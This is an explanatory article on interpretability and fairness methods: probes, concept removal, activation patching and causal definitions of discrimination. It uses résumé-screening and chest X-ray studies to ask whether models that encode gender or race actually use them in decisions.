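# Can a model keep knowing a concept while being prevented from acting on it?

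## What it means for a model to know an attribute and to use it

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It can translate a letter, answer a history question or suggest a salary for a job applicant. Job applications usually contain clues to the applicant's gender, race or age. These are protected attributes, meaning facts about a person that should not influence the decision. A developer who wants a fair decision can try to stop the model from inferring these attributes. A narrower aim is to let the model infer them but stop them from affecting the decision. Whether anyone has achieved this narrower aim depends on what "knowing" and "using" mean inside a network, and each needs its own test.

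Suppose a model proposes a salary after reading a résumé with the name Emily at the top. It can infer that the applicant is probably a woman, but would it propose a different salary if the name were Ryan? *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this question with 2,484 anonymised résumés. Each was completed in twelve versions, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. All five models tested gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 0.98% to 2.82%, whether the prompt cast the model as an ordinary or a senior recruiter. But the women's résumés also contained words like "empathetic" and the men's words like "decisive", so the gap alone does not show that the models relied on the name.

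### Activations, layers, directions and probes

A network processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a vector of thousands of numbers that holds the network's working state for that token. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its output to the activation it received. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, describes this running sum as a shared channel that every layer reads from and writes to. Attention, one of the two main components of a layer, carries information between tokens, which is how information about "Emily" can reach the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

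Activations are points in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some concepts correspond to directions in that space. In the classic example, adding a fixed male-to-female vector to the vector for "king" gives roughly the vector for "queen". An activation's component along a concept's direction measures how strongly it expresses that concept. This picture is useful but easy to apply too broadly. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that saying a concept corresponds to a direction has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. Their examples include two studies of "gender". One looked at word pairs such as king and queen and the other at gender bias in sentences about nurses, so a direction that fits the word pairs may not fit the sentences.

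A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to predict a property of the input. For the résumé model, one would record activations for many résumés from applicants of known gender, train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear version, which takes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. By 2021, when Belinkov critically reviewed the method in *Probing Classifiers*, probing had become one of the standard ways to study language networks.

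### Two tests of knowing

The first test is whether a layer encodes the attribute. A layer encodes gender if a probe can recover gender from its activations better than a constant guess would. Failure is harder to interpret than success, because the probe may be too simple or may target the wrong feature. Lee and colleagues describe a case from a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for black versus white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "my piece" versus "your piece" reached 99%, which showed that the network had encoded the information in a different form.

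The second test is recognition, which means the model can name or apply the attribute when a task legitimately calls for it. Researchers can test this by asking the model, without a probe. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, gave Google's Gemma-2-9B lists of names and asked for a demographic label after each. The model got gender right for 87.3% and race for 94.9%. When the label came before the name, accuracy on race fell to 88.2%, so the result depends on the prompt format.

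Encoding and recognition usually occur together, but not always. In a check by Keita and colleagues, four models saw only an honorific and a name. They identified gender in 99.9% of answers, as expected when an honorific such as "Mrs." indicates it. For Black names, they gave the right race in 45.8% of answers and replied "cannot tell" in 52.1%. That reply may mean that the activations hold no usable signal, or that the model does not commit to an answer based on a name alone. Only examining the activations could show which explanation is right. A recognition test also uses a different prompt from the hiring decision, so it produces different activations. Success on the test shows that the model can infer gender from the name, but not whether it did so while setting the salary.

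### Use as a causal effect

Neither test says anything about whether the attribute matters to the decision. A model uses an attribute if changing the attribute's signal, with everything else held fixed, changes the output. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, put this formally. A classifier f with input O uses a variable M if

P(f(O) | do(M = m₁)) ≠ P(f(O) | do(M = m₂))

for some pair of values m₁ and m₂. The "do" marks an intervention: someone sets M to a value, instead of comparing cases where M happened to differ. The distinction matters for hiring, because men and women in a pile of real résumés also differ in occupation and career history, and a plain comparison would mix those differences in.

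Su and Zhang also give a small proof that recoverable information need not be used. In their example, the internal state consists of two independent numbers, M and Z, and the classifier outputs only the sign of Z. A probe can recover M perfectly, but changing M never changes the output. In the résumé case, M could be gender and Z years of experience. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites a similar finding from research on human vision, in which an object's category could be decoded from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those regions predicted how people categorised what they saw.

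Keita and colleagues came close to the definition with a second experiment on 300 résumés. They varied the name line and the descriptive wording independently, so that a man's name could appear above "empathetic" and a woman's above "decisive". With the wording held fixed, a male name line (name, honorific and pronouns together) raised the salary in three of four models when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter. When it described a senior HR expert with fairness training, the effect was detectable in one of the four, though the others may have had an effect too small to detect with 300 résumés. All four models had identified gender almost without error, so whether a model uses an attribute it knows depends on the particular decision and prompt.

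### The four combinations

Encoding and use can each be present or absent, which gives four cases. The most familiar is an attribute that the model both encodes and uses. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) tests two small models on invented applicants whose race was apparent only from their names. It searches the activations for a subspace (a set of directions) in which swapping one applicant's values for another's would alter the decision just as swapping the names would. The two swaps produced the same decision in 74–85% of test cases, which is good evidence that a race signal inside the model drives the outcome. However, the subspace may also encode income and education, because names hint at these too and the search was for anything that reproduced a name's effect. For Gemma 2B, the best subspace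 for reducing bias had 500 of the 2,048 available dimensions, which is large enough to include this other information.

An attribute can also be encoded and not used. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, added "Sign off as" and a common man's or woman's name to requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. A probe recovered the gender of the name with an accuracy of 0.717, but the name had no significant effect on the complexity of the replies. Gendered phrasing did affect the replies. Wording more typical of women (hedges, "we", "isn't it?") drew simpler and less formal text than wording more typical of men, and a probe could tell the two apart with an accuracy of 0.988. The probe score for names and the lack of effect may come from different models, because Van Koevering and Field took their behavioural results from GPT-4 unless they said otherwise and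 ran the probes on the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

The uninteresting case is an attribute that leaves no trace in the input, so a model can neither encode it nor use it, for example to predict a salary. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) comes near this case with résumés that had no names. Models asked to infer gender from a version without any personal details had a macro-F1 score of 0.472 out of 1, about what guessing between two options would give.

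A model cannot use an attribute it does not encode, since a signal that changes the output has to travel through the activations somewhere. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), which proposed testing for use by removing a property and watching what changes, states that if a probe does no better than chance, the model cannot use the information. Experiments can still seem to contradict this rule. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied an image model that counts shapes, copying the activation of a single shape from a picture with two shapes into the run for a picture with one. In the middle layers, the copy changed the answer from one to two, although linear probes could read little about the count from those same activations. In the final layers, probes read the count with over 90% accuracy, but copying had no effect. The study covers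 only one model and twenty pairs of synthetic images, but it shows why the rule needs a broad search. The rule holds if no probe of any kind finds the attribute anywhere in the network, whereas a linear probe's failure at one layer and one token does not show that the model cannot use the attribute.

### Why encoding without use is the aim

Removing gender from a model completely to prevent discrimination would also remove information the model needs for other tasks. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) lists several. A chatbot should keep to the pronouns a user has asked for. A translator into German has to choose between "der Arzt" and "die Ärztin" for "the doctor". Someone who asks for the first woman to win a Nobel Prize should hear about Maria Skłodowska-Curie. A model that advises on medicines may need the patient's sex, since the recommended dose of some drugs differs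 between women and men. Detecting discrimination also requires the attribute, because an auditor checking whether a screening system offers less to women must first be able to tell who the women are.

Shan and Mueller turn this into a requirement on individual internal features. For each task, they compare the log-probability of the model's answer with the feature present and with the feature set to zero. The difference should be zero when the attribute is irrelevant, as when the model guesses a nurse's gender, and should stay nonzero when it is relevant, as when the model labels a name. They treat the link between professions and education as sometimes relevant and sometimes not, so the requirement doesn't clearly determine what the difference should be in that case.

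The argument for keeping the knowledge is weaker for a program that only scores résumés, because it has no pronouns to translate. The argument is strongest for general-purpose models, where recruiters, translators and auditors all use the same weights (the fixed numbers a network learns in training). But a model that keeps the knowledge may ignore it under one prompt and use it under another, as the two recruiter roles in Keita and colleagues' experiment suggest.

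### Changing the input, the activations or the weights

A developer can intervene at three points, which differ in how much information about the attribute they leave in place. The simplest is the input, where the developer can delete the name or add an instruction not to discriminate. Deleting the name tends to leave other clues. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) reports that after researchers replaced the names and gendered pronouns in letters for medical residents with female ones, models still predicted the applicant's gender with 63% accuracy. In the nameless résumés of *Small Changes, Big Impact*, the score for gender rose from 0.472 to 0.980 when activities, volunteering and hobbies were added back. An instruction leaves the evidence in the text and relies on the model to disregard it. When Nguyen and Tan told Gemma 2B not to discriminate,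 the spread of its hiring decisions across races grew by 137%.

The second place to intervene is the activations during a run. Steering adds a chosen vector to them, and concept erasure transforms them so that an attribute is no longer recoverable. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) discusses one such edit for hiring, which finds a direction that carries the bias and removes each activation's component along it. The weights don't change, so a run without the edit still has everything the model learned in training.

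An edit to a model's weights persists in every later run, whatever the task. Limisiewicz and colleagues changed the weights of several layers in Meta's Llama models, hoping to weaken gender stereotypes ("the salesperson laughed because he") while preserving factual gender ("the king laughed because he"). They measured how strongly each kind of cue pushed the model towards "he" or "she". In Llama 2 7B, the effect of stereotypes fell by about 45%, from 0.234 to 0.128, but the effect of factual gender also fell by about 40%, from 0.311 to 0.187.

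An activation edit avoids that lasting drawback, but it can leave the model without access to the attribute while the edit is on. Suppose the résumé model has to propose a salary and write a short recommendation, and the edit removes gender from every token throughout the run. The salary may become fairer, but the recommendation may call Emily "he". A more local edit can remove too little. Nguyen and Tan found a strong race signal at the final token of the prompt, with the best match at layer 10 of Gemma's 18 for university admissions and layer 12 for hiring. An edit confined to that spot would leave the signal at the name itself, where a probe could still find it and attention in a later layer could retrieve it. Whether the model still knows the attribute therefore depends on which layer, token and run one examines, and on whether the edit is on.

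## How to test whether encoded information is used

A probe may recover gender from a résumé model's activations even if the model doesn't use gender to set the salary. The probe has its own weights, and the model's later layers may combine the activations differently or ignore what the probe found. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) call an encoding functional if the model relies on it for its predictions, and spurious if a probe can read it but the model doesn't rely on it. A powerful probe can also score well by fitting noise. To check for this, Barez and colleagues describe training the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its score on the real labels is little evidence that the activations encode the concept.

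Passing this check shows only that the model encodes the information. Testing whether the model uses it requires changing the information inside the model, either by removing it or by replacing it with the corresponding information from another input.

### Removing what the probe finds

Elazar and colleagues called their removal test amnesic probing and ran it on BERT, a Google language model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. They studied grammatical properties, such as a word's part of speech or whether it begins a phrase. The test has four steps.

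1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove the direction the probe reads. If h is the activation and w is the probe's weight vector, the edited activation is h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w. Then train a new probe on what is left and repeat until no probe does better than guessing the most common label. This loop is called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP.
3. Pass the edited activations on to the rest of the model and measure how often it still predicts the right word.
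4. Remove the same number of randomly chosen directions from the original activations, and compare the damage.

The last step matters because removing many directions harms a model regardless of what they encode. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and INLP removed 738 of them to erase a word's dependency label (its grammatical role, such as subject or object). Before the removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. Its accuracy was this high because the input included the word being predicted.

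| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal (most common label) | Word accuracy after targeted removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
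| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes found phrase boundaries easily, but removing them did not reduce BERT's accuracy when the word it had to predict was visible. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal (0.085). When the researchers hid the word, removing phrase boundaries reduced accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for removing random directions.

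The dependency result is much weaker than a fall from 94% to 7% suggests, because random removal alone brought accuracy down to 12%. As a second control, Elazar and colleagues attached the true label to each edited activation and retrained the output layer. This should have restored the original accuracy if INLP had removed only the property. Accuracy roughly recovered for part of speech (to 92.7% for the fine-grained version) but reached only 73.8% for dependency labels, so INLP had removed other useful information as well.

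In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties in the table. With INLP, random removal now did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three, which leaves no evidence that BERT used those two. They then tried two methods that change the activations less. For each label, mean projection finds the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for all other labels, then removes that direction. LEACE erases a property so that provably no linear probe can recover it. Both methods needed only 41 directions for dependency labels, compared with 779 projections for INLP in this repeat.

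With so few directions removed, the random control became almost harmless, and word accuracy stayed above 93%. Targeted removal still lowered accuracy, to 65.4% with mean projection and 71.0% with LEACE for fine part of speech, and to 79.5% and 86.8% respectively for dependency labels. Giving the labels back raised accuracy above 96% in every case. The repeat therefore supports the claim that BERT uses these properties, but the effects are far smaller than in the 2020 figures. Dependency labels had seemed to matter most in 2020, but in the repeat they mattered less than fine part of speech.

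This is encouraging for gender or any other attribute with two labels, because mean projection then removes only one direction and should do little other damage. But removing so little is more likely to leave some of the information behind. Barez and colleagues point out that unchanged behaviour after removal does not show that the model ignored the information, since the model may hold a second copy or compute the answer another way. Lasri and colleagues found such a case in BERT, which uses separate subspaces for the grammatical number of nouns and of verbs. Similarly, removing a gender direction learned from names might leave intact the one the model uses for pronouns.

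Their remedy is to test the removal on a task that requires the property. In "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", choosing "goes" over "go" requires knowing that "boy" is singular. If a model still chooses correctly after the removal, the removal missed the encoding the model relies on. A résumé audit could use this check by asking the edited model for the applicant's pronoun. If the model still answers "she", an unchanged salary doesn't show whether the model uses gender.

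### Copying an activation from one run to another

Activation patching replaces activations instead of deleting information from them. The researcher starts with two inputs that differ only in the attribute, such as the same résumé with the name "Emily" or "Ryan" at the top. They run the model on both and save the activations, then rerun it on Emily's résumé with one activation replaced by its counterpart from Ryan's run. If the salary the model proposes moves towards Ryan's, that activation carries something about the name that affects the salary.

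To define the effects, let a be the résumé headed Ryan, a′ the one headed Emily, and Y the salary. M is one component of the network, such as a single attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer). Y(a′, M(a)) is the salary from Emily's run with M's output copied from Ryan's. Then:

- the total effect is Y(a) − Y(a′), the gap between the two ordinary runs;
- the indirect effect through M is Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′), the change when only M switches to Ryan;
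- the direct effect is Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′), the change when everything except M switches to Ryan.

"Direct" here means only that the effect bypasses M. It may still pass through hundreds of other components. Every component in a transformer can be bypassed this way, because a running sum carries earlier layers' output past it.

One might expect the direct and indirect effects to add up to the total, but they do so only if M and its bypass do not interact. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, define the interaction as

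INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

and show that the two directions of patching treat it differently. Copying Ryan's activation into Emily's run, which researchers call denoising, gives the indirect effect as defined above. Copying Emily's activation into Ryan's run, called noising, gives that effect plus the interaction. Many studies have treated the two as interchangeable measures of a component's importance.

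Suppose the model proposes $60,000 for Emily and $62,000 for Ryan, and both M and a second component carry the name's effect. In one version of the model, either component alone is enough to raise the salary, while in the other, both are needed.

| | Either component is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Emily's run | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Emily's run with Ryan's M | $62,000 | $60,000 |
| Ryan's run with Emily's M | $62,000 | $60,000 |
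| Ryan's run | $62,000 | $62,000 |
| Effect of M by denoising | $2,000 | $0 |
| Effect of M by noising | $0 | $2,000 |
| Interaction | −$2,000 | +$2,000 |

In each version, one of the two methods shows no effect from M. A developer who plans to block M in ordinary runs needs the noising figure, because it measures the effect of that block. When either component can produce the whole pay gap by itself, the noising figure is zero and blocking M would leave the gap intact, even though M carries a gender signal.

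Real networks show the same pattern. Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and then have John give something to someone, so the right next word is "Mary". They measured the right name's logit (the score the model gives a possible next token) minus the wrong name's. One attention head that copies names had an effect of 2.575 by denoising, the largest of all 144 heads, but only 0.294 by noising. The interaction of −2.281 accounts for the difference.

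Groups of heads can also interact in unexpected ways. Knocking out the 26 heads identified as responsible for the task lowered the model's preference for the right name by about 4.75, while knocking out all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other heads help while the 26 are working but push towards the wrong name once the 26 are removed. Blocking several gender-carrying components at once may therefore have an effect that can't be predicted from testing each one alone.

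How much this matters depends on the inputs. The interaction is at most the product of how far the swap moves M, how far it moves the bypass, and how sharply the later layers curve in between, so it is usually small when the text changes only a little. When the two inputs differed in one singular or plural word, denoising and noising ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.996), but on a gender-bias dataset the correlation was only 0.603. Changing a first name is a small edit, but given the second result, an audit should probably patch in both directions, which takes only one more run per component.

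### Copying only part of an activation

An activation encodes much more than gender, so researchers often copy only its component along one direction. They commonly find this direction with distributed alignment search, which trains the direction so that copying the component along it changes the output in the desired way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a search can find a direction that produces the desired change even though the model does not normally use it.

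Their smallest example has one input x and three hidden units with values (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it always equals x. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero. The patch takes a value from a run with x = 5, measured along the direction that mixes the first two units equally, and inserts it into a run with x = 1. The first unit differs by 4 between the runs, and the patch splits this difference between the first two units, so the hidden values become (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the x = 5 run, even though the third unit, which carries the signal in every ordinary run, has not changed.

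They found something similar in GPT-2 small, on the same Mary and John task, in a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the other main component of a layer besides attention. Copying the whole MLP activation strengthened the model's preference for the right name by 8%, the opposite of the intended effect. Copying a single learned direction removed 46.7% of that preference. When they took out the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, the figure fell to 13.5%, which suggests that most of the effect came through a normally dormant route. For a direction learned in the running sum, the same treatment reduced the figure much less, from 140.7% to 127.5%.

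Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that activations normally vary in directions that the next weights cancel out, so the finding is a fact about geometry, not an illusion. They also applied the stripping test to the third unit in the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as faithful. The output was 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct answer. However, their calculation leaves the stripped vector at less than half its original length. Rescaling it to length one restores the output to 5, but the misleading direction also gives 5 when rescaled. With or without rescaling, the test cannot distinguish the two in a network with a single output. Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 evidence is easier to accept. The learned MLP direction flipped the model's answer in only 4.2% of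 cases, which they read as a failure to find any relevant structure.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a simpler check that compares the effect of copying the learned direction with the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place. Copying the whole activation requires no training, so it transfers only what the network computed there. They prove that when an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part add up to approximately the effect of copying the whole. If copying Ryan's whole activation raises Emily's salary by $100 and copying one direction alone raises it by $300, then the rest of the activation must lower it by about $200, and the direction's larger effect does not make it a purer measure of gender.

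Across six small models, directions trained with the usual objective had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. For one verb in a film review, the whole activation carried 9% of the total effect on the model's answer, while the learned direction produced 86%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the whole activation's effect, most of the excess disappeared. Using the difference between two groups' average activations, which requires no search, also gave an effect close to the whole activation's on most tasks.

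Nguyen and Tan found the race subspace in Gemma 2B through a search of this kind, so its match with the effect of swapping names is easier to interpret alongside the result of patching the whole activation at the same place. Patching the whole activation can also miss signals. Two gender signals might cancel within one activation, in which case copying all of it would show no effect, but removing only one signal would let the other affect the output.

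### Race and age in medical images

Researchers can test the same distinction in medical imaging, where the datasets are larger and the decision has a right answer. Networks can infer a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists are not trained to do. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a linear probe on a chest X-ray model predicted sex, age and race from 480 images better than three experienced radiologists. If a network trained to detect disease also encodes race, it could base a diagnosis on race.

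An early study tested whether a disease detector used race by freezing the detector, replacing its final layer and training the new layer to predict race. The new layer succeeded, and the researchers concluded that such detectors risk using race. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, replied that the new layer has different weights from the one that predicts disease, so its success doesn't show that the detector uses race. The two layers may combine the same features differently, in which case race is irrelevant to the diagnosis even though a probe can find it. Or disease and race may be so correlated in the features that solving one task partly solves the other. Retraining the final layer can't distinguish these cases because it succeeds in both, so Glocker and colleagues also trained networks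 on both tasks together and inspected how the features separated patients.

They also showed that unequal error rates do not settle whether a detector uses race, because the rates can differ between racial groups even when it doesn't. In one of their two datasets, 41% of scans from White patients showed fluid around the lungs, compared with 33% of scans from Black patients, who were also five to eight years younger on average. After the researchers resampled the test images to balance such differences, part of the gap in error rates disappeared.

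*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) varies how strongly a model encodes an attribute, such as age, instead of removing the encoding. The method trains many versions of a detector with an extra task that strengthens or weakens the encoding, then checks whether unfairness rises and falls with the encoding's strength. In some cases it did not, so the encoding could not explain the unfairness. Because each version is trained separately, the results are evidence about a way of training detectors and only indirect evidence about any one finished model.

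*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found age, race and sex encoded in disease models for X-rays, skin images and eye scans, and concluded that this encoding leads to fairness gaps. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether diagnosis uses such encoded information, with 230,697 X-rays from 60,518 patients. They subtracted from the activations of six pretrained image networks whatever a linear model could predict from a patient attribute. They then retrained a simple classifier for each of ten findings, such as pneumonia, and measured the drop in AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

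| Attribute | AUROC of a probe for it | Average drop in diagnostic AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Removing the attribute that was easiest to read caused the smallest drop. How strongly an attribute and a finding occurred together in the patients' records explained about half of the variation in the drop. Reliance on race also did not track unfairness. The network with the smallest racial gap in diagnostic accuracy tied for the largest drop after race was removed, and the average racial gap across nine networks was 0.069, dozens of times larger than the drop.

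These small drops do not show that the classifiers ignored race. The removal was linear, and a nonlinear probe could still recover race afterwards with an AUROC of 0.91. When Kim and colleagues repeated the test with nonlinear removal, the order of the attributes stayed the same. Sex and race still had small effects, about five times smaller than that of heart failure. A bigger problem is that the classifier was retrained, whereas amnesic probing leaves the rest of the model unchanged. A retrained classifier can use other features that stand in for race. The drop therefore measures how much accuracy depends on having race in the activations. An existing classifier could use race heavily even if a retrained one does almost as well without it.

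Accuracy can also stay the same when decisions change. Removing an attribute could change the diagnosis for many patients but leave the AUROC almost the same, if the new errors replaced old ones. The problem is worse in hiring, where there is usually no correct salary to score against, so a test of whether the model uses the attribute has to measure whether the proposed salary changes.

Unlike race and sex, age was one of the three attributes whose removal reduced accuracy the most, after heart failure and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). Many heart and lung conditions become more common with age, so a classifier that relies on age may be using it much as a doctor would.

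## Which routes from an attribute to a decision are forbidden

Age is relevant to a diagnosis but not to a hiring decision. Even within hiring, an attribute can influence the decision by several routes, and people disagree about which are unfair. A developer who wants to stop a model from using race has to specify which routes to block, because that choice determines how race can still influence the decision.

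### Three routes and 15 points

A causal graph shows each variable as a node and each direct influence as an arrow. Each variable has an equation that computes it from its direct causes and a noise term that covers everything else. An intervention such as do(A = 1) replaces the equation for A with a fixed value, and the other equations then compute how the variables that depend on A change.

Take an invented hiring system. A is 1 for applicants from a favoured racial group and 0 for everyone else, Q measures qualifications, R is a number computed from the home address, and S is the applicant's score:

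Q = 2A + U_Q
R = A + U_R
S = 3Q + 4R + 5A

The noise terms U_Q and U_R average zero and do not depend on A. The favoured group's qualifications are 2 units better on average, perhaps because it had better schools. Changing A from 0 to 1 raises the score by 3 × 2 = 6 points through qualifications, 4 × 1 = 4 through the address and 5 directly, for a total of 15. A résumé usually has no field for race, so for a language model the direct arrow stands for whatever the model infers about race from other clues, such as the name.

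If the developer deletes A from the formula and keeps the other weights, 10 points remain. (A retrained system would often put more weight on the address, which can stand in for the missing A.) Deleting the address as well leaves the 6 points that run through qualifications. Some people think those 6 points should be allowed, and others want to remove them too.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a definition under which all 15 points have to go. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, counting everything that would have followed from that change. For a person with features X = x and attribute A = a, the predictor Ŷ has to satisfy

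P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every output y and every other value a′. In words, keep the person's noise terms U, switch the group, rerun all the equations, and the chance of each decision should stay the same.

Suppose an applicant has A = 1, Q = 3 and R = 3, and so scores 26. The first step is to work out the noise terms, which are U_Q = 1 and U_R = 2. Then set A to 0 and recompute the rest, which gives Q = 1, R = 2 and a score of 11. The system fails the test by 15 points. A score computed only from the noise terms would pass, for example

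3U_Q + 4U_R = 3(Q − 2A) + 4(R − A) = 3Q + 4R − 10A.

This formula contains A, with a weight of −10, because the system needs the attribute to cancel its effect on qualifications and address. Kusner and colleagues give a car insurance example in which aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, and members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices on colour alone overcharges members of that race. In a linear model, adding race as an input fixes this by letting the insurer separate out the part of the colour preference that reflects aggression.

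Kusner and colleagues tested the idea on 21,790 US law students by predicting first-year grades. One fair model regressed entrance-test scores and earlier grades on race and sex, then predicted from the part of those scores and grades that race and sex did not explain. Its typical error was 0.918, compared with 0.894 for a model that left out race and sex and 0.873 for one that used everything. The comparison probably overstates the loss of accuracy, because it scores each model against first-year grades, which Kusner and colleagues consider biased too.

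*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) argues that counterfactual fairness adds little to demographic parity, which only requires decisions to have the same distribution in every group. According to the paper, every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and a trivial modification makes any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair. In the hiring example, the first claim holds because the noise terms are independent of A. The second claim depends on the modification. If the score were 3U_Q + 4U_R for one group and −(3U_Q + 4U_R) for the other, symmetric noise would give both groups the same distribution of scores, but switching an applicant's group would turn a high score into a low one. A reply, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), rejects the equivalence.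 Whichever paper is right, a counterfactually fair score in this example cannot keep the 6 points that run through qualifications.

### Direct, indirect and path-specific effects

US courts have often asked a narrower question. In a 1996 ruling, a federal appeals court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way towards an employee of a different race if "everything else had been the same". Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, turns this into a formula, the natural direct effect. Writing Z for the mediators, here Q and R, it is

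NDE = E[S(1, Z(0))] − E[S(0)].

S(1, Z(0)) is the score when A is 1 but each person's qualifications and address are what they would have been with A at 0. The example gives 5 points, the average gain if the system treated applicants from the other group as members of the favoured one and nothing on their résumés changed. The natural indirect effect does the opposite:

NIE = E[S(0, Z(1))] − E[S(0)].

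This is the 10 points those applicants would gain if they had the favoured group's qualifications and addresses but the system still treated them as outsiders. In this example the two effects add up to the total of 15 because the score contains no interaction between A and the mediators. Activation patching estimates the same two effects, with a network component as the mediator.

The indirect effect combines 6 points from qualifications with 4 from the address, which many people would judge differently. A path-specific effect separates them. For a chosen set of routes π, it is

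PSE_π = E[S(A = 1 along π, A = 0 along all other routes)] − E[S(0)].

If π contains the direct route and the address route, the effect is E[S(1, Q(0), R(1))] − E[S(0)] = 9. This is how much group membership adds when it changes the address and the system's treatment of the applicant but does not change qualifications. *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) and *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) both define discrimination through such effects, and *PopResume* (2026) applies them to language models that screen résumés.

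### Listing what is allowed or listing what is forbidden

Judging every route separately is tedious in a large graph. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, suggest labelling variables instead and offer two definitions.

A resolving variable is one that the attribute A influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if some route from A reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. If Q is resolving, the 6 points are acceptable and the other 9 are not.

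A proxy is a variable that the attribute influences and that should not affect the decision. The score is free of proxy discrimination if setting the proxy to different values makes no difference:

P(S | do(R = r)) = P(S | do(R = r′)) for all r and r′.

The example fails, because each extra unit of R adds 4 points.

The definitions differ most on variables that nobody has labelled. Suppose the score also depended on gaps in employment, and race affected those gaps. The test for unresolved discrimination forbids that influence until someone justifies it, while the test for proxy discrimination allows it until someone labels the gaps a proxy. The proxy test also allows the 5 direct points, because that effect does not pass through the address. This weakness matters less for a language model that infers race from names, because an auditor can label the name as a proxy too.

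Avoiding either kind of discrimination can require information that a developer might prefer to hide from the system. Suppose living near good employers improves people's qualifications, so that address R adds βR to qualifications Q. Deleting the address from the formula would leave its influence inside Q. To remove that influence, the system has to compute Q − βR, which requires the address. Similarly, Kilbertus and colleagues show that a predictor without access to A generally cannot remove unresolved discrimination without also losing some of the influence that resolving variables make acceptable.

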